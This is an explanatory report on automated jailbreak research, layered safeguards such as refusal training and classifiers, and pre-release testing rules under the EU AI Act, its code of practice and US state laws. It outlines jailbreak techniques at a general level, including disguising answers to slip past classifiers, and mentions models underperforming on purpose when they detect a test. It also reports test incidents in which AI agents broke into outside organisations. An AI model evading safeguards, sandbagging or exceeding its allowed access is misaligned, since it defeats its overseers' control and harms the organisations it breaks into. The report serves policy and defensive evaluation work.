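# Automated jailbreak research and the rules for testing frontier AI models before release

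## Safeguards, jailbreaks and testing before release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available when it is released. Such models write software, plan laboratory work and find security flaws, and the same abilities can help someone who wants to make a weapon or break into a computer network. Developers therefore fit them with safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Developers and outside evaluators attack a model before its public release to learn how hard it is to jailbreak. This practice is called red teaming, or often adversarial testing in laws.

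Programs now do much of the work of finding jailbreaks, with little or no human help. As they improve, a test that seemed rigorous a year earlier can look inadequate. Laws, voluntary frameworks and government evaluators increasingly call for developers to provide evidence that their safeguards work, but there is less agreement on what counts as good evidence. For instance, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research institute GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse are effective or how they compare across models.

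### The layers of safeguards

Developers combine several safeguards because each has known weaknesses. The first can come before training, when a developer removes documents on weapons development from the training data so that the model never learns the most dangerous material. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a survey of practice among the leading developers that make up the Frontier Model Forum, describes three limits of this filtering. Much of the knowledge also has good uses, and a model that knows nothing about pathogens can't help with vaccines. A model can also combine harmless facts into a harmful answer, and a user can supply the missing knowledge in the conversation.

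Refusal training changes how a model behaves without removing the underlying ability. The developer shows the model examples of requests to decline, or rewards it for declining them, until it refuses a plain request for something like bomb-making instructions. This is enough to stop a casual misuser. But according to the Frontier Model Forum, the same request may succeed if someone rephrases it, breaks it into steps or sets it in another context, and further training on a few dozen harmful examples can undo the refusals.

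The next layer is a classifier, a separate, smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described the version that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. They wrote a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about permitted and restricted content, and had a language model generate examples of both kinds of exchange. They then trained two classifiers on these examples. One checks the incoming request, and the other scores the answer as the model produces it, word fragment by word fragment, and can cut it off partway. A later version needed less computing than the first, but still increased total computing by 23.7% and refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

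Attackers could exploit the two-classifier design by getting the model to disguise its answer so that it looked innocent to a classifier that had not seen the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addressed this with a classifier that reads the question and answer together. To save money, the system first screens exchanges with a "probe", a very light check that reads the model's internal computations, and sends only suspicious ones to the heavier classifiers. The finished system flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

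Even a good classifier struggles to detect a harmful project that is split into innocent-looking requests or spread over many accounts. Developers can therefore add safeguards that focus on the user, such as verifying identities, reserving the riskiest abilities for vetted customers, or releasing a model in stages. They can also search past traffic for patterns of misuse and ban the accounts responsible. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which sets out the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, describes this offline detection as a layer beyond refusals and classifiers. It also describes a stricter refusal boundary for accounts the company assesses as higher risk.

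The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sorts safeguards by purpose. System safeguards stop people with access to the model from getting harmful behaviour out of it, access safeguards stop dangerous people from using it at all, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two working as new jailbreaks appear. Maintenance safeguards are easy to forget because they aren't visible on release day.

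A developer loses much of the safeguard stack when it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone running the model on their own machines can switch off the classifiers and cheaply remove the refusals, and the developer can no longer patch those copies. What follows therefore applies mainly to models that users reach through a developer's own service.

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, shows how the layers work together. Besides blocking some requests, its classifiers hand certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and copying the model's abilities to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The classifiers also have a safety margin, which means that Anthropic deliberately blocks some probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful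 ones get through. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic describes this margin as much larger than in any earlier launch and concedes that users would find the false alarms frustrating.

### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot that can discuss every detective novel in its catalogue but is trained never to give away an ending. When a reader asks it to name the murderer, it politely refuses. The reader then puts the same question inside a longer text that makes answering seem proper, and the chatbot names the murderer. The added text is the jailbreak. It is narrow if it works for only one or a few novels, and universal if the reader can reuse it for almost any novel in the catalogue and get a full and correct ending each time.

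Safety researchers worry most about universal jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues define one as an approach that works reliably on the vast majority of queries in a domain and yields highly detailed, specific harmful information. The definition reflects what an amateur would need: reliable answers, because amateurs cannot check scientific claims themselves; answers to most queries, because they need help at many different steps; and detail, because general knowledge is not enough to complete a laboratory procedure. This reasoning suits chemistry and biology well, but it is weaker where a single answer could do the damage, such as a working software exploit.

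Definitions of a universal jailbreak vary, which matters when someone announces one. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text works across many requests, even in unrelated domains. Sharma and colleagues require it to work in only one domain. Testers also have to turn "the vast majority" into a number. Cunningham and colleagues set eight target questions and counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. They counted an attack as universal only if it got answers to all eight at that level of detail.

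Anthropic describes minor jailbreaks that get past the classifier but reach only the safety margin, which is material the developer blocked out of caution. Narrow jailbreaks that reach actually harmful material are more serious, but the company rates most of them as low to moderate in severity because each gives the attacker so little.

These distinctions explain why public evidence on jailbreaks seems contradictory. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, observed that models look trivially easy to break on social media but very hard to break in some company papers. Both impressions can be accurate. On one model, Davies's team needed about five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other harmful requests, because the developer had concentrated its defences on biology. A screenshot of a model being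 offensive is therefore weak evidence about its weapons safeguards.

### Two evaluations for one decision

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when nothing restricts it, while a safeguard evaluation tests how well the safeguards keep an attacker from those capabilities. For example, Anthropic released the model underlying Fable 5 in a second form, Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards and only for a small group of trusted partners. In Anthropic's tests of skills such as writing exploits, Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Opus 4.8. Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers caught the requests and passed them to Opus 4.8. A tester who looked only at Fable 5's scores would have wrongly concluded that the underlying model had no unusual ability in this field.

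A release decision depends on both what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Jailbreaking a model with no dangerous capabilities is only an embarrassment for its developer, but if the model is highly capable, the decision depends on how much effort an attacker would need to use those capabilities. Members of the Frontier Model Forum therefore measure capability first. If a model crosses a set threshold, the developer must strengthen its safeguards and test them before deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rules out deploying a model with "High" capability until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the associated risks, and at the "Critical" level it extends this requirement to development. Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level, for cybersecurity, and the company delayed parts of its development and release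 while it strengthened the protections.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives little support for skipping the second evaluation on the ground that more capable models are better at spotting trickery. It compared models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and found that differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in robustness (R² = 0.097). The developer's effort mattered far more. Breaking one leading system took ten minutes of expert time and a publicly known attack, while breaking another, released six months later, took more than seven hours and a new attack. The institute had still found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

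The two evaluations are also linked because getting round a safeguard can make the model perform worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model normally answered 74.2% correctly, but under two jailbreaks that scrambled requests and answers, its scores fell to 32.3% and 49%. A tester who records only that the model complied would overstate what the attacker gained. But developers cannot rely on this loss of accuracy, because the UK AI Security Institute's universal jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a comparable model with no safeguards.

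### From hand-written prompts to automated search

The first well-known jailbreaks were texts that people wrote by hand and shared online. "Do Anything Now", from the early days of ChatGPT in 2022 and 2023, was a universal jailbreak, which users could add to almost any forbidden request. From 2023 researchers increasingly used programs to find jailbreaks, and developers responded with the classifiers of 2025 and 2026. In the first large trial, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a guarded model for rewards of up to $15,000, and nobody found a universal jailbreak in an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. However, that prototype refused far too many harmless requests for ordinary use. Cunningham and colleagues did further red teaming on a system of the same two-classifier type, and attackers found four universal jailbreaks, after 27 hours of work on average. Attackers then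 spent more than 1,700 hours on the team's own final design without finding a universal jailbreak. A month later, in February 2026, AISI published an automated method that refines its attacks using only the model's responses. CNAS credits this method with opening a new era of easier jailbreak discovery.

An automated jailbreak method is a program, often itself an AI model, that searches for jailbreaks with little or no human help. Some of these programs write new variations on known tricks. Sharma and colleagues used a language model in this way to produce training examples for their classifiers. Other programs use the target's replies to adjust their next attempt. In many tests a skilled person directs the tools, and adding tools can change the result. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in an intermediate version of the 2026 classifiers. Cunningham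 and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The first consequence of automation for policy is that repeated jailbreak attempts become easy. If a safeguard fails on 5% of attempts, a person who tries twice without success will probably give up, but a program that makes 50 attempts would have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the attempts were independent (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Real attempts are not fully independent, and a developer may ban the account long before the fiftieth, but a safeguard with a low failure rate per attempt can still provide little protection against an automated attack.

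Automation also makes attacks repeatable, so they can be used as tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra describes rerunning jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to make sure they are still blocked, then adding new rounds of automated red teaming. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds against each of 54 models on the same biological and chemical misuse tests. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI put the cost of a reliable jailbreak at under $300 for two leading models, and found none below an estimated $14,000 for two others. Figures like these are more useful to a regulator than a developer's assurance that its model is robust.

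Automation also saves criminals time. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute took seven hours to develop one attack, and the institute expected a novice to need far longer to develop a similar one. A program that contains the experts' skill removes much of that difference for anyone who obtains it, which is one reason testers publish results more freely than methods.

### The testers and the order of the work

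AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tests frontier models and their safeguards and has studied more than 30 systems since 2023. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the US Department of Commerce and does similar testing. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act.

Anyone who runs or judges a release test starts with what the rules require, first in the European Union and then in the United States and elsewhere. Developers already write documents to match these rules, such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which ties the company's practices to a Californian law and the EU's code of practice. The next step is to decide what the safeguards must withstand, including the attacker's time, money and skill. The choice of attacks and attackers depends on that decision, as does how testers measure and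 report resistance. Governments and independent evaluators then run their own tests. The work continues after release. Anthropic, for example, suspended Fable 5 for nearly three weeks after a reported jailbreak led the US government to impose export controls. Someone has to judge how serious each new finding is, and the researchers who make these findings need a channel for reporting them and legal protection.

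## What European Union law requires

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to carry out adversarial testing, but it states this duty in a single clause. Almost all the detail on how to test comes from a voluntary code of practice, which most large Western developers have signed.

### The models and companies the law covers

In the AI Act, a "provider" is a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. Providers of any general-purpose model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. If a model has "systemic risk", its provider must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

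The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely through products that other companies build on the model. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Because this threshold stays fixed as newer models become more capable, it can cover models that rivals surpassed long ago.

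These duties still apply when a provider offers the model only inside its own chatbot. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model also counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a product and makes that product available. Some purely internal uses are exempt, but not for models with systemic risk.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission can enforce them from August 2026 for new models and from 2027 for models that were already on the market, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

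### One clause and a voluntary code

Article 55(1)(a), which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces, requires providers to evaluate their models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". As part of this evaluation, they must conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and mitigate systemic risks. The clause does not mention jailbreaks, specify how long testing should last, or set a passing result.

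European standards bodies may eventually fill that gap with a "harmonised standard", a technical standard that companies can follow to be presumed compliant. Until then, Article 55(2), as the German data-protection consultancy DATUREX reproduces it, lets providers rely on a code of practice. Providers that follow neither must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* appeared on 10 July 2025. Independent experts, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), wrote its Safety and Security chapter. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement to date of how the EU expects frontier developers to test their models. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories,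 but not Meta. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which governs adversarial testing.

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Signing it reduces a provider's administrative burden, but the Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* points out that the Commission also uses the Code when it assesses the alternatives that non-signatories propose. A non-signatory that tested less than the Code requires should therefore expect to explain why.

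### Evaluating what the model can do

Signatories begin by identifying risks, four of which are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over a model. For each risk, they write scenarios of how the harm might occur. These scenarios shape the later tests by determining which attackers are relevant.

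Measure 3.2 of the Code requires model evaluations that are at least state of the art. The listed methods include red teaming, question sets, simulations and "human uplift studies", which measure how much a model helps people with a task. Testers must also spend some time on open-ended exploration, in case the model does something that nobody thought to test for. Under the scientific requirements in Appendix 3, results should be accurate in the test setting, informative about behaviour outside it, and reproducible by others. The Code's glossary mentions adequate sample sizes, tests of statistical significance and repeated runs under different conditions as ways to show this.

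Appendix 3.2 deals with elicitation, the technical work of drawing out everything a model can do. Providers must be at least as good at this as the misusers in their own scenarios. If a scenario involves criminals who run the model inside an agent program with hacking tools, typing questions into a chat window is not an adequate test. Testers must also give the model the tools it will have in ordinary use, and reduce the risk that it deliberately underperforms because it has detected a test.

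Refusals can also distort these results. A model that declines to answer a question about pathogens may appear to lack the knowledge, so Appendix 3.4 requires enough engineering support to find and fix refusals that lower the measured capability.

### Attacking the safeguards

Measure 5.1 requires a provider's safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". Its two examples of such pressure are fine-tuning attacks, in which someone trains the model further to remove its refusals, and jailbreaking. The measure lists many of the usual safeguards, including filtered training data, refusal training, checks on requests and answers, and staged access, but lets the provider choose among them. The provider must take into account how it will release the model, including whether it will publish the weights, when making that choice.

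Appendix 3.3 requires providers to test whether their safeguards work, including under attack, using techniques that are at least state of the art. The more heavily the release decision relies on the safeguards, the more testing they need. A provider whose model can barely help someone trying to make a poison may reasonably test its biology classifier lightly. But if the provider concedes that the model would be too dangerous to release without safeguards, the case for release depends almost entirely on the classifier, so the testing has to be broader and deeper.

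Providers must consider whether the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has already bypassed them, and how likely it is that their effectiveness will change. The last requirement matters most for automated jailbreak research, because attack programs improve and a safeguard that works now may fail a few months later. A provider that reports only that current attacks fail has left out part of the assessment.

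### Testers, access and time

Appendix 3.4 of the Code sets out what a testing team needs. Team members should combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question, and the Code gives a relevant PhD or three years' work in the field as examples of suitable qualifications. Where appropriate, they should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, to the model's written reasoning, and to internal data such as activations, the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. They also need enough computing power for long and repeated runs. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate testing period for most risks and methods.

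Under Appendix 3.5, qualified independent evaluators must test the model in addition to the provider's internal testing. They must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider. The provider may not store or analyse their inputs and outputs without permission. In a jailbreak test, this restriction keeps a company from quietly reading the attackers' prompts and patching only those.

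A provider can go without outside evaluators if it searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody suitable. It must then treat the missing evidence as additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The AI Office is still working out which outside evaluators count as qualified. In July 2026 it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposed system for scoring evaluators on skill and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. It is also considering giving evaluators closer access. The Commission's *Call for participants* announced a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's.

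### The release decision and the Model Report

Measure 4.1 requires providers to define in advance what level of risk they will accept. For each of the four compulsory risks, they must set measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. They then compare the evidence with these criteria and add a "safety margin".

The Code's safety margin is an allowance for error in the risk assessment, unlike the safety margin in Anthropic's classifiers. It must cover the possibility that testers failed to draw out the model's full abilities, that those abilities will improve after the assessment, or that attackers will circumvent the safeguards. A provider whose evidence puts the risk just below its limit should therefore conclude that the risk is too high. The Code does not set the size of the margin.

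Measure 4.2 allows the provider to go ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take whatever steps are needed, such as withholding the model, restricting access to it or withdrawing it if it is already on sale. It must then strengthen its protections and repeat the assessment. The provider makes this judgement itself, since the Code does not require the AI Office to approve a release.

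The provider must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. In the report, the provider justifies its decision, including the margins it applied, and describes the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It also compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when the model's abilities are fully drawn out. The report includes the relevant evaluation results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, a description of the safeguards' limitations, and any available reports from outside evaluators. Providers publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

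### How research changes the legal standard

The chapter repeatedly uses the phrase "state of the art". The glossary defines this as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology that goes beyond "best practice", meaning the approach providers generally accept as best at a given time. A company therefore can't defend an outdated test by showing that its competitors use the same one. The Code does allow a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk.

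A published attack can raise this standard without a change to the law. After AISI published an automated attack method in February 2026, for example, a provider that had tested its classifiers only with hand-written prompts would have found it harder to argue that it was using state-of-the-art techniques.

The definition does not settle whether one paper is enough to change the standard, how soon providers must adopt a new method, or what happens when researchers announce a result but withhold the attack. The AI Office can examine such cases because Measure 10.1 requires signatories to record why they chose a particular method and to produce that record on request.

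Research can also reopen an assessment that a provider has completed. Under Measure 7.6, the provider must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for release has been materially undermined. A material improvement in evaluation methods can be one such ground. Measure 1.3 sets a similar trigger for the provider's overall safety framework, which describes how it manages these risks. One example in the measure is that safeguards have become, or are likely to become, materially less effective. Even without a trigger, providers must generally send an updated Model Report on their most capable models every six months.

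### A stronger attack two weeks before launch

Suppose a provider's tests show that its new model, without safeguards, would give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, so the case for release depends on its safeguard classifiers. Outside evaluators have attacked the classifiers for four weeks without finding a universal jailbreak. The provider has just confirmed its safety framework, which the Code requires it to do by two weeks before launch. Then a university group publishes an automated attack that defeats a competitor's similar classifiers in a few hours.

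The provider should first find out whether the attack works on its own system. The attack's success against a competitor is a reason to test, but it is weak evidence about classifiers that were trained differently. If the group has published its method, the provider's engineers can run it within days. If not, they may have to ask the group for help or build their own version.

If the classifiers withstand the new test, the provider can keep most of its earlier work, because the Code does not require providers to repeat assessments that are still appropriate. The provider adds the new test to its Model Report. It should also reconsider how long its safeguards are likely to last and whether its safety margin is wide enough, since attacks have just improved, perhaps faster than it expected.

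If the classifiers fail, the provider must reassess the risk. It may have assumed that only well-funded experts could get past them, but a novice with the right program now can. That changes the scenario, the estimated probability of harm and probably the conclusion that the risk is acceptable. The launch can't then go ahead as planned. The provider could postpone it, limit the model to vetted users or retrain the classifiers, but in each case it must repeat the risk identification, analysis and acceptance steps. It should test a retrained classifier against the older attacks again as well as the new one, because fixing one weakness can create another.

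The capability evaluation can usually stay as it is. Testers ran it on a version of the model with few or no safeguards, and an attack on the classifiers does not change what that version can do. But if the new method gets better answers from the model than the testers did, they have not met Appendix 3.2's requirement to match the abilities of real misusers, and should repeat the affected tests.

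The outside evaluators tested the old classifiers, and the Code does not specify whether they must return after a fix. Without a retest, though, the provider would have no independent evidence about the safeguards on which its decision now rests. Two weeks contain only ten business days, and the Code gives 20 as an example of an appropriate period for most evaluations. That is not a fixed minimum, and a team with its tools already in place could run a narrower test more quickly. Nothing in the Code suggests that a launch date justifies skipping the retest.

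A provider can submit the full Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim version with its justification for release. The provider must still decide before launch that the risk is acceptable.

If the same attack had appeared two weeks after the launch, the provider would have had "a reasonable amount of time" to update its report. The model could have stayed on the market in the meantime, unless the provider found that the risk was no longer acceptable. A company therefore gets more time to respond if it launches just before an attack appears, which is an awkward incentive when attack research moves this fast.

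### The exemption for similarly safe models

Signatories do not need outside evaluators, six-monthly reports or a published summary for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier "safe reference model". To qualify, the new model must not raise any materially different risk scenario. It must score no higher than the reference model on relevant capability benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and must have no known differences, including in its safeguards, that would materially increase the risk.

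This makes sense for a smaller or cheaper version of a model that has gone through the full process. But a model that was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can also serve as a reference model without having gone through that process, if the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable.

A new jailbreak can provide such grounds if it shows that the reference model's safeguards no longer keep the risk acceptable. The model then loses its reference status, and providers of other models can no longer rely on comparisons with it. They have six months to find another reference model or complete the work they skipped. Six months is long compared with the pace of jailbreak research, but the ordinary duty to keep safeguards sufficiently robust still applies during that time.

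### No numerical pass mark

The Code does not define "sufficiently robust" numerically. It sets no maximum attack success rate, no minimum number of hours that a safeguard must withstand attack, and no minimum cost for a jailbreak. It also does not specify an attacker budget for jailbreak tests, though it does describe an attacker's resources for the theft of model weights. When providers protect weights, the outside threats they must consider include a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million.

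One reason to leave the number out is that any fixed threshold would soon be outdated. Another is that a single figure would hardly suit both a public chatbot and a service for a few vetted laboratories. But without a number, regulators struggle to compare companies. GovAI finds that the rules give providers "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate and report biological risks, and that differences in methods, baselines and reporting formats make the results hard to compare. It also finds that evaluations less consistently cover trusted-access programmes, where vetted users may face weaker safeguards.

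Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that providers still decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that they do not have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. Her criticism is strongest on public disclosure, because signatories already have to explain their release decision to the AI Office in the Model Report and keep records of key decisions for it. Outsiders have no right to those records.

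### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission, when evaluating a model, request access to its weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, potentially at every level of access that the provider's employees have. The Commission can appoint independent experts to test on its behalf, and it can require the provider to switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. The provider then could not watch the attacks during a jailbreak test and adjust its safeguards in response.

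Providers do not need the AI Office's approval to launch a model. But the same regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market, even before it opens formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act.

Whether the AI Office can use these powers well depends partly on its staff. Shortly before the powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff members worked on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

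The Commission first used the new powers in August, when it demanded information from leading developers about security, safety and copyright, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported. In October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On the same day, Noovo Info's *L’UE s’inquiète d’une course à l’IA au détriment de la sécurité* (2026) reported that the EU feared fierce competition was leaving companies too little time and money to test their models properly.

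*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that two of the requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic. During tests, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient.

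*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by 6 December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. Officially, it had sent only requests for information and was still assessing the replies. These cases are about models that escaped from tests, so they may reveal little about how the Commission would judge a provider whose safeguards were bypassed by a jailbreak.

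### The dispute over testing before release

The Act exempts research activities. Some lawyers argue that the exemption prevents the Commission from acting on either incident because both happened during testing. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's preparations disagree, and think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The wording of Article 55 partly supports the Commission's case. Article 55(1)(b) requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its release and use (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*). Signatories of the Code have also accepted that risk management covers development before a model reaches the market. But a voluntary code can't extend the scope of the Act, and a duty to consider the risks of development does not necessarily bring every experiment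 under the AI Office's supervision. The Commission's case looks stronger for further tests of a model already on the market than for tests of one that nobody outside the company has used.

The breadth of the exemption matters less for jailbreak testing than it may seem, because a provider that launches a model must still have documented adversarial testing of it, even if the exemption covers the tests themselves. A broad exemption would matter more for models that a company keeps in its laboratory, and for the AI Office's ability to intervene during a dangerous test.

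## What the United States and other countries require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest developers of frontier models to publish their own safety rules and follow them. None of these laws mentions jailbreaks or adversarial testing, which the EU AI Act does mention. The federal government relies on voluntary arrangements, although a bill in Congress would add licensed outside assessors and emergency powers.

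### Three state laws on one template

California's *Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) has applied since January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it is the first of the three to require an annual outside audit. The senate passed it by 52 votes to 5 and the house by 110 to none. *IL SB0315* (2026), from the legislative tracker LegiScan, lists no amendment between the two votes. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, by which date large developers must register with the state. The duties to publish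 a safety framework and hire an auditor begin a year later.

All three laws cover models whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ operations. That is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A small company can therefore release a very capable model and face only the lighter duties, or none if training took no more than 10²⁶ operations.

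Lawyers describe the state laws differently. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork, whereas DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common regulatory model. "Common model" fits the rules on safeguard testing better, because the relevant clauses are almost identical. The laws differ mainly in their deadlines and penalties, and in the audit that Illinois requires.

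### The harms that count

The state laws deal with "catastrophic risk", which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

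This definition excludes information that people can already find in substantially similar form outside an AI model, so a jailbreak that produces only textbook chemistry does not create a catastrophic risk under state law.

The definition leaves a larger gap for cyberattacks. If a criminal jailbreaks a model and directs it through each step of a break-in, a human is overseeing the attack, so it probably falls outside the definition. Yet developers build cybersecurity classifiers largely to stop people from using models in this way. A company's state-law risk assessment might therefore not need to cover a serious weakness in those classifiers.

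### Testing under the developer's own framework

Each law requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, several of which bear directly on a release test. The developer must describe how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how it applies "mitigations" (safeguards and other protective measures), and how it reviews whether they are adequate before deployment. It must also describe how it uses third parties to assess the risks and how well the mitigations work.

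Developers choose their own tests. SB 53 and the other two laws do not specify any attack methods, testing period, attacker budget or passing result. Read literally, SB 53's clause on third parties requires only that a developer describe its approach, so a company could comply by explaining that it seldom uses outside testers. That would look bad, but the statute does not clearly forbid it.

*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide by the model evaluation organisation METR for laboratory staff, compares California's SB 53 with the EU's code of practice. Its section on model evaluation standards describes only the EU code. Kodama and Chen find New York's law very similar to California's, except that it requires faster incident reports and a more detailed framework.

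New York requires more detail because a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the ten topics, while California requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. A sentence promising "appropriate red teaming" might satisfy California but would be harder to defend in New York. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can also issue rules to implement the law, and could perhaps use them to explain how much detail a framework needs on safeguard tests. The statute mentions additional reporting and publication requirements, so the office's power to demand information is clearer than any power it has to prescribe an attack method.

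New research affects developers' obligations less directly under these laws than under the EU code, which has a "state of the art" standard. The state laws require developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", which usually take longer to develop. Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year but need to update them only "as appropriate". SB 53 did not oblige a Californian developer to try the automated attack that AISI published in February 2026, unless the developer had promised in its own framework to test against new methods.

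### Information published at launch

Developers must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. For smaller developers, the report covers basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, the extent of third-party involvement, and other steps they took to fulfil their framework. Developers can include this information in the system card, the technical document that usually accompanies a new model.

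A summary does not have to include an attack success rate or say how many hours testers spent attacking the model. A reader might learn that outside experts tested the biology safeguards and that the company considered the remaining risk acceptable, but not how close the experts came to a universal jailbreak. Illinois will require the summaries in a machine-readable format to make developers' claims easier to verify, but the format does not add detail.

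Giving outside testers early access does not trigger the reporting duty. The laws' definition of deployment excludes access whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, and Illinois also excludes access for research. A company can therefore let a red team attack an unreleased model for months before it has to publish anything.

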